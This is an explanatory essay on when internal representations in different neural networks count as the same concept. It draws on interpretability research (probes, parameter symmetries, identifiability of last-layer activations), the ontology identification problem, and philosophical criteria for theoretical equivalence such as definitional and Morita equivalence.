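# When two internal representations in a neural network count as the same concept

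## Comparing what two networks have inside

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by adjustable numbers called weights and combines the results into a new list. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights until the errors are small. The numbers in the middle layers result from this training, not from anyone's choice, and two networks that do the same job can end up with very different ones.

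The question of when different sets of numbers represent the same concept arises in comparing two separate networks, two layers of one network, or one network at two stages of training.

### Activation vectors, features and probes

An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer produces for one input. A layer with 512 units produces a vector of 512 entries, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information the network can use.

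A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, often as a direction in the space of its activation vectors. In the classic example, described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Adding the same vector to that of a masculine word therefore gives roughly the vector of its feminine counterpart. The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks encode features as directions. It does not hold for all features, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. But plenty of evidence supports it for some features. For example, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites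 activation vectors as sums of a few items from a learned dictionary. When they strengthened the activity along that direction, the model wrote more about the bridge.

To find out whether a layer holds some piece of information, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activation vectors. The result can depend heavily on which property they choose. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello games. Simple probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 per cent. The network did encode the state of the board, but in terms of player and opponent rather than black and white.

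A successful probe can mislead too. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) penalise complicated probes in *PolyPythias* because an unpenalised probe can learn to assign the right labels even to random vectors. And as Lee and colleagues stress, a probe shows at most that information is present in a layer. Finding out whether the network uses that information takes an intervention, in which researchers change the activation and observe what changes downstream. The difference between information being present and being used matters a good deal for the latent-knowledge problem, which is how to find out what a model believes from its internals.

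### Content and what carries it

Philosophers of mind have long separated two things that the word "representation" runs together. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, bring the distinction to neural networks. The content of a representation is what it is about: a dog's head, a positive sentiment, the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The vehicle, or carrier, is the activity inside the system that does the representing. On a map, the ink lines are the carrier and the territory is the content, to take the comparison from the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*

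The same essay shows how easily machine learning researchers confuse the two. It collects passages that use "feature" for a part of the network (features "are connected by weights") and others that use it for something in the picture, such as the colour red. Below, "feature" always means the property, and the direction that encodes it belongs to the carrier.

Comparing two networks means asking whether their patterns of activity (the carriers) match and whether the contents of those patterns match. The first question can be answered by recording the activity and comparing it. The second also depends on what gives a pattern of activity its content, which philosophers disagree about. Williams and colleagues note that some theories start from the information that activity carries about the surroundings, while others start from a correspondence between the structure of the activity and the structure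 of some domain outside the network.

### Why two trainings give different numbers

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. Van der Wal and colleagues assembled ten training runs for each of five sizes of the language model Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs for each size differed only in their seeds, with the same code, settings and text collection. In *Context Staircase* (2026), much smaller networks that learn to add numbers end up with visibly different arrangements of their embeddings (the vectors that stand for individual symbols) when only the seed changes.

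Reducing the training error does not require removing these differences, because the error depends only on the outputs, and many settings of the weights give exactly the same outputs. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways this happens. Swapping two hidden units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the entries of the activation vector but leaves the output unchanged. Rescaling is also possible with a common type of unit, the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling a ReLU's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doubles its activity without changing the output.

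Linear networks, which only multiply and add, allow far more changes to the hidden layer that leave the output the same. If W1 is the table of weights leading into the hidden layer and W2 is the table leading out, an input x gives the output W2 W1 x. For any invertible matrix Q, meaning a linear change of the hidden numbers that can be undone, replacing W1 with Q W1 and W2 with W2 Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged because Q and its inverse cancel. The hidden layer, however, now holds Q W1 x instead of W1 x. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) took a network that links items to their places in a hierarchy and chose weights that still solved the task perfectly but made the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant.

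*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) finds that the same is true of nonlinear networks. In a nonlinear network with one hidden layer and more hidden units than it needs, one can add a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, then duplicate and rescale it at will. These changes don't affect the output, but they do change which inputs have similar hidden vectors. As a result, two networks that compute exactly the same function can have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their hidden vectors.

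These examples were constructed, so they don't show what ordinary training does. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine separately trained Pythia models of 70 million weights each. A sparse autoencoder fitted to one model reconstructed another model's activation vectors less accurately than a constant guess of the average vector. After McCann applied one fixed rotation to the second model's vectors, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on the model it was fitted to. So a large part of the difference between the models was in their coordinates. On multiple-choice questions, van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between Pythia models trained from different seeds, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so McCann's description of such models as computing the same function is too strong. Real pairs of networks tend to differ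 in behaviour as well as internally, and it is hard to tell how much of one difference comes from the other.

### The agent that makes diamonds

A version of the same problem came up earlier in work on how to give goals to artificial agents. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its ontology, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. If the agent later replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer be defined.

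Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent's model of the world uses the atomic physics of about 1900, represents every carbon atom as an object of type 6, and lists which atoms are bound to each other. The programmers write a goal that counts type-6 objects bound to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the agent learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects. The count is now zero whatever the agent does, although the world contains as much diamond as before.

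A person in this position would say that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and carry on. The Arbital entry has no general rule for that step. Restricting the agent to the old physics doesn't help either. Its simplest explanation of quantum experiments would then be that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating a quantum world. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe around that computer, with unpredictable effects on ours.

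Ontology identification is the problem of finding what corresponds to a human concept in an AI system's own model of the world. Arbital describes two sources of difficulty. People may not know what diamond, for example, ultimately consists of, or they may know and still be unable to locate it in the agent's model. According to the entry, the second difficulty will probably arise first, since an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics. Retraining a network from a new seed creates a similar situation, because the numbers inside the network change even though the world it represents is the same.

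Some cases require a decision as well as a search. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, but two more neutrons. The old goal didn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the old physics didn't include neutrons.

De Blanc's proposed remedy was to translate between the agent's old and new models. In his test case, an agent has the goal of standing at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that the corridor has five. A program searched for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let each model stand in for the other in predicting what the agent would see and where it would move. The best result of ten runs matched the right-hand end of the old corridor with the right-hand end of the new one, as hoped. De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc and too slow for large models.

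Interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, also needs a way to decide when two representations are equivalent. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim about representations that extends beyond a single trained model has to specify this. Sun and Toneva (2026) give a practical reason in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*: if a small model works in the same way as a large one, researchers can study the small one and apply the results to the large one.

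### Networks A, B, C and A*

Four very small networks are enough to show most of the disagreement. Each takes two numbers, x1 and x2, stores two numbers in its hidden layer, and outputs x1 + x2.

| Network | What it stores | How it gets its output | Stored for (2, 1) | Stored for (1, 2) | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x1, x2) | adds the two stored numbers | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 |
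| B | (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) | takes the first stored number | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 |
| C | (x1 + x2, x2) | takes the first stored number | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | 3 |

A, B and C are linear and give the same output for every input, so the change of hidden numbers described above can turn any of them into any other. For the input (2, 1), B and C have the same activation vector, (3, 1), but the 1 in B is the first input minus the second, while the 1 in C is the second input. These two values differ for the input (1, 2), where B has −1 and C has 2.

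C's output depends only on the first stored number, so a probe can also read x2 off the second one even though nothing later in the network uses it. If x1 increases by one and x2 stays fixed, C's stored vector moves by (1, 0), so C stores x1 along that direction. To read x1, however, a probe has to subtract the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between the vector that represents a feature and the vector that recovers it.

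The fourth network, A*, has the same weights as A. The two differ only in their training data, which was pairs of temperatures for A and pairs of prices for A*. Given (2, 1), both store (2, 1) and output 3. A 2 in the first position corresponded to a temperature of two degrees in A's training and a price of two dollars in A*'s.

Asking which of these networks represent the same things is similar to asking when two theories, perhaps in quite different vocabularies, give the same account of the world. Philosophers of physics call the second question theoretical equivalence. The two literatures have largely developed separately, so the comparison is an analogy, not an established result. Together they suggest five answers.

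- Same behaviour: two representations have the same content if the networks that contain them give the same output for every input.
- Mutual translation: they have the same content if there is a way to turn each network's activation vectors into the other's and back again without loss.
- Same pattern of similarities: they have the same content if the inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other, and likewise for those far apart.
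- Same role in the computation: they have the same content if the rest of each network uses them in the same way, so that matching interventions have matching effects.
- Same thing represented in the world: they have the same content if they stand for the same objects or properties outside the network, whatever the numbers look like.

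## The view that matching behaviour is enough

Two theories are empirically equivalent if they agree on every observable prediction. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, describes this as the minimum that philosophers usually require to count two theories as one. Newton's theory of gravitation and general relativity predict almost the same orbits for planets far from the sun but measurably different ones for Mercury, so they can't be the same theory.

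Some philosophers went further and held that agreement on every prediction is also enough. Hans Reichenbach took this view in 1938, as did Adolf Grünbaum and Wesley Salmon in the 1960s. The corresponding view for neural networks is that the same behaviour means the same content.

### The case for stopping at predictions

Operationalism supports the view by treating a theory as only a tool for making predictions, so two theories that always make the same predictions don't differ in substance. Verificationism supports it by holding that a claim has meaning only if measurement or mathematical proof could check it. If two theories agree on everything testable and differ only over some hidden entity, a verificationist concludes that the sentences about that entity are meaningless and so can't express a disagreement. A milder version allows those sentences a meaning but holds that words such as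 "electron" get it entirely from their connections with observation. Any remaining difference between the two theories is then a matter of definition, like the choice between miles and kilometres.

Verificationism has few defenders now, but Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, comes close to the same conclusion without it. He argues against the thesis that every theory has rivals that all possible evidence would support equally well. Defenders of the thesis often offer pairs of theories, with a proof that no observation could distinguish them. Norton thinks these examples fail because, if such a proof is short enough for a journal article, the two theories must be very similar in structure, and then nobody can rule out that they are one theory in two formulations.

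Newton's mechanics, for instance, included a state of absolute rest. In one version of the theory, the solar system as a whole is at absolute rest, and in another it moves through space at constant velocity. No observation can distinguish the two, and the proof is short because absolute rest plays no part in any prediction. Norton calls this superfluous structure, meaning something that appears in the theory but plausibly represents nothing physical.

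The argument supports a presumption at most. In *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, Magnus and Frost-Arnold (2010) discuss the general strategy of declaring two apparent rivals to be the same theory, and they interpret an argument adapted from Norton as making that strategy the default. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, treating such rivals as notational variants requires very strong assumptions about how theoretical claims get their meaning. Verificationism was one such assumption, and the argument was appealing because it seemed not to need it.

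### Bohmian and standard quantum mechanics

The philosopher Clark Glymour replied in the 1970s as a scientific realist, someone who thinks physical theories make claims about the world beyond their observable consequences. If two theories agree on all observations but contradict each other about something else, at most one is true. Glymour added that we might have better evidence for one than for the other.

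The best-known test case is from quantum mechanics. In the standard formulation, particles never have definite positions, and experimenters can measure many different quantities. In Bohmian mechanics, particles always have exact positions, and every measurement is ultimately a measurement of position. The theories also differ in their laws and in whether they are deterministic. Yet physicists and philosophers widely regard them as empirically equivalent. Showing this requires redescribing every measurement in the standard theory as a measurement of position, and making assumptions about what measuring devices are possible.

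Weatherall notes that people rarely take standard quantum mechanics and Bohmian mechanics to be the same theory. A verificationist would have to, and would also have to call the question of whether particles have positions between measurements meaningless. The implications of Norton's argument are less clear. One could call the exact positions superfluous, since the standard theory makes the same predictions without them. But many philosophers of physics argue that the standard formulation is inconsistent or incoherent and that Bohmian mechanics is not, and they consider the positions necessary. Agreement on predictions doesn't settle this dispute over which parts of a theory are superfluous. Glymour proposed a stricter test, definitional equivalence, which requires that each theory's vocabulary be definable in the other's.

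### What changes with networks

None of these philosophers was writing about neural networks, and the analogy fails at an important point. We can't check whether particles have positions beyond what quantum mechanics predicts, but anyone with a network's weights can inspect how it computes its outputs. Network A stores (x1, x2) and network B stores (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), and this difference is as observable as the sum that both produce. Even a verificationist should accept that A and B differ inside. A defender of the behavioural view has to say that content depends only on which outputs go with which inputs, so A and B differ only in how they encode the same content.

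This view has some support in the case of A, B and C. The proof that they agree on every input takes one line, so Norton's presumption applies, and they may be one network written in three coordinate systems. The second number in B, x1 − x2, also looks like superfluous structure, because nothing later in the network uses it. But B and C can store the same numbers with different meanings, as they do for the input (2, 1), and this difference can't be expressed in terms of behaviour alone.

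The presumption also depends on having the short proof, which we lack for two separately trained networks that agree on a test set. Their agreement is also of a weaker kind. Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, separates data equivalence from empirical equivalence. One can always construct a rival that fits the same data as an accepted theory. It is much harder to construct one that is empirically equivalent, because the two theories must share every consequence that can be stated in observational terms. If two language models give the same answer to every question in a benchmark, that establishes only data equivalence. Having the same score may not establish even that, since the models can fail on different questions. Nobody can establish empirical equivalence by trying inputs one at a time, because there are far too many.

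Behaviour is still a necessary check on any claim that two whole networks are the same, because a single input on which their outputs differ refutes the claim. But differing outputs don't show where in the networks the difference lies. For example, a network that shares A's hidden layer but outputs x1 − x2 gives a different output from A on almost every input, even though the two hidden layers hold the same numbers.

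### When equal outputs fix the last layer

In many models, behaviour constrains the activations of the last layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models give exactly the same output probabilities, their last-layer activation vectors differ only by an invertible linear change. This is a result about identifiability, the property that behaviour fixes a model's internals up to a stated set of harmless changes.

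The theorem covers models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, have a vector g(y) of the same length for every possible label y, and compute the probability of each label as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)).

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum runs over all labels y′. Language models such as GPT-2 have this form, where x is the text so far, f(x) is the last layer's activation vector, and the labels are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next.

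The theorem also requires a condition called diversity. In both models, there must be M pairs of labels whose differences g(yA) − g(yB) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. That takes at least M + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has vectors of 768 entries and about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough labels. An image classifier with ten classes and vectors of 512 entries can't meet the condition.

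The proof is short. Take two models with the same probabilities, and call their vectors f, g and f′, g′. In each model, divide the probability of label yA by the probability of label yB. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

(g(yA) − g(yB)) · f(x) = (g′(yA) − g′(yB)) · f′(x).

Each pair of labels therefore gives one linear equation connecting the two activation vectors. M independent pairs give M equations, enough to solve for the M entries of f(x). The solution is f(x) = R f′(x), where the invertible matrix R is the same for every input.

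A, B and C show what happens without enough labels. They output a single number instead of probabilities, but the same counting applies, because matching that output gives only one equation for two stored numbers. A network that stored (x1 + x2, x1²) and output the first number would give the same output as all three on every input, but no linear transformation would turn its vectors into theirs.

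Roeder and colleagues also compared the four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were much closer to being linear transformations of one another than three earlier layers were. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because the models differ in width and don't give identical outputs, but the pattern is what we would expect from it.

There is no comparable result for the rest of the network. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. Even in the last layer, A differs from B and C by an invertible linear change, so the theorem does not refute the view that these networks store different things.

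### Nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly equal outputs don't guarantee nearly equivalent activation vectors. This limits how useful the theorem is in practice.

They start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For each label, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the label's probability in the first model. A label with almost no probability in either model hardly counts, even if its probability is a thousand times higher in one than in the other.

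The proof constructs two models. In the first, all the label vectors have the same length but different directions, and the activation vector for each input points most nearly towards its correct label. The second model is made by shuffling the label vectors among the labels and moving each cluster of inputs along with its label. Every input is still nearest to the right label, at the same angle as before, but the clusters have new neighbours. With a suitable shuffle, no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. As the label vectors in both models are lengthened, the probability of the correct label approaches 1 in both, so their outputs converge, but the activation vectors don't change.

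In a simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, and the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This measure is 1 when two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other and 0 when they have no linear relation.

This is compatible with the earlier theorem because that proof uses logarithms of probability ratios, and the ratio between two tiny probabilities can be as informative as the ratio between two large ones. For example, a classifier shown a photograph of a cat might assign a probability of one in a million to "chair" and one in a billion to "spaceship". These probabilities help determine the activation vector's position. Models must match on them to agree exactly, but can differ on them almost without limit and still agree closely by the KL measure.

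The evidence from ordinary training is less clear. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with activation vectors of only two numbers. Pictures of trucks ended up between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other. The two networks had nearly the same error on test images (losses of 1.19 and 1.18), but their outputs were not close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The pair therefore shows that equally good networks can differ inside, but not that networks with nearly equal behaviour can. In a simpler task, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar activation vectors.

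Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) show in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that a small enough distance between two models' logits does guarantee that their last-layer vectors are nearly linear transformations of each other. Logits are the scores f(x) · g(y) that a model converts into probabilities, and the distance between them gives unlikely labels full weight. The KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no probability falls below some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot be higher than 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million, which makes the guarantee useless.

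The same paper reports an experiment on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher classified pictures of birds with 91 per cent accuracy, and a linear probe could read attributes such as crest colour from its activation vectors with 92 per cent accuracy. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence between their outputs and the teacher's classified the birds with 93 per cent accuracy, but probes on their vectors recovered the attributes only 6 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 3. For students trained to match the teacher's logits, probe accuracy was 72 to 75 per cent. A student can therefore classify birds as accurately as its teacher but lack most of the attribute information that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Differences in behaviour may explain some of the gap between the two groups of students, because those trained on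 logits ended up closer to the teacher even when measured by KL divergence.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose whole behaviour can be shown in one image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces an image, and the activity of any hidden unit can be drawn in the same way. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones would have offspring. Kumar and colleagues took another network with the same layout, started it from random weights, and trained it in the conventional way until it drew effectively the same skull.

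The two networks differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and distinct units control the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show a disorderly patchwork, and the left and right halves match only in the final image. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate pieces of the network do what one piece could do, and entangled because changing one aspect of the image disturbs others that should be independent of it. Adjusting a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas doing so in the trained network distorts the picture.

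A simple rotation is unlikely to explain the disorder in these networks. The trained network could have had the same organisation in different coordinates, since one rotation accounted for a large part of the difference between McCann's Pythia models. But the disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation in each layer instead of at single units, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time.

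Their hypothesis is that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too. The evidence for that is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate mechanisms for the same operation. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, which could mean that the mechanisms had merged or just that it now had enough of them to cover both cases. Because this evidence consists of wrong answers, it can't establish that two models with the same answers differ inside, as the skull networks do.

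Internal differences of this kind affect what happens when training resumes. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built a network by hand to compute y = |x| from two ReLU units, one receiving x and the other −x. They trained other networks from scratch on the same function. Then they trained both kinds further on positive inputs only, moving the target slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, twenty times. The hand-built network kept the original function on negative inputs much better than the networks trained from scratch. It lost this advantage when the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't fit the symmetry built into its weights.

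A, B and C also stop giving matching outputs after one training step on the input (2, 1) with a desired output of 4 instead of 3. The step changes only the output weights, adding to each 0.1 times the stored number it multiplies. For the input (1, 2), all three gave 3 before the step, but afterwards A gives 3.4, B gives 3.8 and C gives 4.1.

A defender of the behavioural view could reply that this is still behaviour. If we include the outputs a network would give after any further training, then A, B and C never matched in the first place. But this view differs from the one Reichenbach's position suggests, because it makes sameness depend on how a network would respond to changes in its weights. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the fractured networks in similar terms, distinguishing representations that are equivalent under observation from those that also agree under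 intervention.

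## The view that content is the same when each side can be translated into the other

Networks A, B and C store different numbers, but anyone who knows what one of them stores for an input can work out what the other two would store. On the translation view, this is why they have the same content. Similarly, Newton published his *Principia* in Latin, and its English and French translations contain the same theory of mechanics.

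Translation between theories is harder to define, because the mathematics can change along with the words. In the 1970s Glymour and W. V. O. Quine each proposed a definition. Philosophers and logicians have since worked with three main criteria, listed here from strictest to most permissive: definitional, Morita and categorical equivalence.

### Definitional equivalence

Glymour's criterion applies to theories in first-order logic, a formal language with words such as "and", "not" and "equals", and the phrases "for every x" and "there is an x". Each theory has a signature, which is its own vocabulary of predicates such as "is heavier than", names for particular things, and symbols for functions. It also has axioms, which are its basic assertions in that vocabulary. A model of the theory is a collection of things and an interpretation of the vocabulary that together make all the axioms true.

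An explicit definition introduces a new symbol by means of the old ones. For a predicate p it has the form

for every x, p(x) ↔ φ(x),

where ↔ means "exactly when" and the formula φ contains only old symbols. Names and function symbols need an extra safeguard. Before anyone can define a name as "the thing that is φ", the theory must already imply that exactly one thing is φ, or else the definition would bring in a new claim about the world.

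A definitional extension is the original theory plus an explicit definition for each new symbol. Li (2025), in *Theoretical Equivalence as Representational Equivalence*, calls what the extension adds a free lunch. Three results cited by Barrett and Halvorson (2015) in *Morita Equivalence* support this description. Every model of the original theory expands into a model of the extension in exactly one way. The extension has no new consequences in the old vocabulary. Every formula with new symbols is equivalent to one without them.

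Two theories are definitionally equivalent if each has a definitional extension in their combined vocabulary and the two extensions have exactly the same consequences.

Linear orders, which arrange things in a single line as size arranges the whole numbers, are a simple example. One theory of them uses the symbol < and has three axioms:

- Nothing is less than itself.
- If x < y and y < z, then x < z.
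- If x and y are different, then x < y or y < x.

Another theory uses ≤ instead:

- For any x and y, x ≤ y or y ≤ x.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y.

These theories can't have the same consequences as they stand, because neither has any sentence with the other's symbol in it. But each can define the symbol it lacks:

x ≤ y ↔ (x < y or x = y)

x < y ↔ (x ≤ y and x ≠ y)

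We add the definition of ≤ to the first theory and the definition of < to the second. To show that the extended theories are equivalent, we have to derive the axioms and definition of each from the other. We can derive the definition of < in the first theory as follows. There, "x ≤ y and x ≠ y" means "(x < y or x = y) and x ≠ y", which reduces to "x < y and x ≠ y". Since nothing is less than itself, x < y already implies x ≠ y, so this is just x < y. To derive the definition of ≤ in the second theory, we start with "x < y or x = y", which becomes "x ≤ y or x = y". This is just x ≤ y, because the first axiom for ≤ implies that x ≤ x. Both derivations rely on an axiom, so they wouldn't work for arbitrary relations.

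### Why the translation has to return

Quine's 1975 proposal looks very similar. He suggested that two formulations express the same theory if they make the same predictions and we can replace the predicates of one with formulas of the other so that the first becomes logically equivalent to the second. Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, show that the logical part of this test is too easy to pass. Here is one of their examples in everyday terms. According to one theory, exactly one thing exists, and it is red and round. According to another, exactly one thing exists, and it is red but may or may not be round. If we replace "red" in the second theory with "red and round", we get the first. Yet the second theory, unlike the first, doesn't settle every question that its vocabulary can express.

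The test can also succeed in one direction and fail in the other, which is odd for a test of sameness. It too readily counts different theories as the same, so rival theories that make the same predictions look rarer than they are.

Barrett and Halvorson repair the proposal by requiring a translation F from the first theory into the second and a translation G back. Each must turn consequences of one theory into consequences of the other. In addition, a formula φ that goes across and back has to come out as something the starting theory treats as equivalent to φ:

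φ ↔ GFφ.

The same must hold for formulas that start in the second theory. Theories that meet these conditions are intertranslatable. Barrett and Halvorson prove that definitionally equivalent theories are always intertranslatable, and that the converse holds if the two theories share no symbols. So Quine's repaired proposal is essentially the same as Glymour's.

Two theories that share symbols can be intertranslatable without having a common extension. One example is the pair "exactly one thing exists, and it is red" and "exactly one thing exists, and it is not red". Swapping "red" for "not red" turns each into the other, and swapping twice restores the original, so they are intertranslatable. But they have no common extension, because they contradict each other. They are rival theories if "red" means the same thing in both, but we can treat them as one theory if "red" is only a symbol whose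 meaning can differ between them.

The requirement to return to the starting formula affects which theories count as equivalent, as Barrett and Halvorson (2020) show with another pair in *Theories Are Not Partially Ordered*. In both theories, exactly one thing exists. The first has infinitely many properties p0, p1, p2 and so on, with no rule about which of them the thing has. The second has infinitely many properties q0, q1, q2 and so on, with one rule: if the thing has q0, it has all the others. Barrett and Halvorson compare q0 to a light switch.

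Each theory fits inside the other. Translating p0 as q1, p1 as q2 and so on makes the first theory a part of the second with no loss. In the other direction, we translate q0 as p0, and every other q as "p0 or the p with the same number". But p0 doesn't survive the round trip. It becomes q1 and comes back as "p0 or p1", which is a weaker claim. Other translations don't help, since Barrett and Halvorson prove that the two theories are not definitionally equivalent. This is surprising if one thinks of theories as like sets, because two sets that each fit inside the other can always be matched one to one.

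### Building lines out of points

Barrett and Halvorson also argue that definitional equivalence is too strict. It allows a theory to define new predicates, names and functions, but not new kinds of object. A theory's sorts are the kinds of object it has variables for, and definitionally equivalent theories must have the same sorts. For example, suppose one theory has a single sort and two predicates, p and q, and its axioms are that everything is either p or q, nothing is both, and there is at least one of each. Another theory has two sorts and no axioms. Both amount to the claim that there are two kinds of things, but they can't be definitionally equivalent.

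Morita equivalence removes this restriction by allowing four ways of building a new sort from old ones. The new sort can consist of pairs of existing things, the members of two sorts combined but kept distinct, or the things that satisfy some formula. It can also be a quotient, in which things that are equivalent in some respect count as one, much as we count 1/2, 2/4 and 3/6 as one number. Two theories are Morita equivalent if a finite number of these steps, along with ordinary definitions, can extend both to theories with the same consequences. In the example above, we extend the first theory by selecting the things that are p and the things that are q to form two new sorts, and we extend the second by combining its two sorts into one.

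Geometry is the best-known case of theories that can be translated into each other. Alfred Tarski formulated Euclidean geometry with points as its only objects, others have used only lines, and David Hilbert used both. The points-only theory has a predicate for three points being in a straight line. To build lines from points, we take all pairs of different points and count two pairs as the same line if all their points are in a straight line. To build points from lines, we take pairs of lines that cross and count two pairs as the same point if they cross at the same place.

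LeBrun (2025), in *Equivalent Theories and Ontological Commitment*, shows how Playfair's axiom is expressed in a theory with only points and in one with only lines. The axiom states that for any line and any point not on it, there is a line through the point that never meets the first line. In the points-only theory, it states that for any three points p, q and r that are not in line, there is another point s such that no point is in line both with p and s and with q and r. In the lines-only theory, two lines that cross replace the point p. If they cross somewhere off a line x, there must be a line through the crossing that doesn't meet x.

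*On Dualities and Equivalences Between Physical Theories* (2018) favours the looser criterion because that criterion counts the geometry of points and the geometry of lines as the same theory. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Nelson Goodman thought that if the two geometries are equally correct, this supports conceptual relativity, roughly the idea that what exists depends on the concepts we choose. Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, agree that the two geometries are equally correct in a precise sense, but argue that this does not threaten realism.

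### Equivalent theories with different objects

Still, if a theory that refers only to points and a theory that refers only to lines give the same account of the world, we need to explain how. The theories may even differ on how many things there are. Suppose that, in a simple geometry without Playfair's axiom, two lines with three points each cross at one point. There are five points, and joining the remaining pairs adds four lines, for a total of six. LeBrun mentions a case with these totals, where there are five things according to the points-only theory and six according to the lines-only theory.

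LeBrun sets out the problem as three claims that can't all be true:

- Equivalent theories are committed to the existence of the same things.
- A theory is committed to exactly those things that its "there is" sentences are about.
- Some equivalent theories have "there is" sentences about different things.

LeBrun rejects the claim about "there is" sentences. It goes back largely to Quine, and most metaphysicians accept it.

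Barrett and Halvorson would instead say that if points are constructions out of lines and lines are constructions out of points, the two geometries describe the same things in different languages. LeBrun replies that this makes a common philosophical method useless. A philosopher who doesn't believe in holes might replace "there is a hole in this cheese" with "there is a perforation in this cheese", hoping to avoid saying that holes exist. But the two theories of cheese are definitionally equivalent, so on Barrett and Halvorson's view the replacement changes nothing. This is a problem only for people who want to use the method, and LeBrun suspects that Barrett and Halvorson would happily give it up.

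Jill North holds that two theories can carry the same information while one represents reality more directly, and that we can then believe in the objects the more direct theory posits. LeBrun objects that scientists have no evidence favouring either geometry, so a philosopher who claims to take ontology from science shouldn't pick one as true.

LeBrun suggests that a defender of Morita equivalence should respond to the disagreement over numbers by refusing the question "how many things are there?" and answering only "how many points?" or "how many lines?". Gottlob Frege made a similar remark about a pack of cards, which can be counted as one pack, four suits or fifty-two cards. This seems reasonable, and it removes one obvious argument against Morita equivalence.

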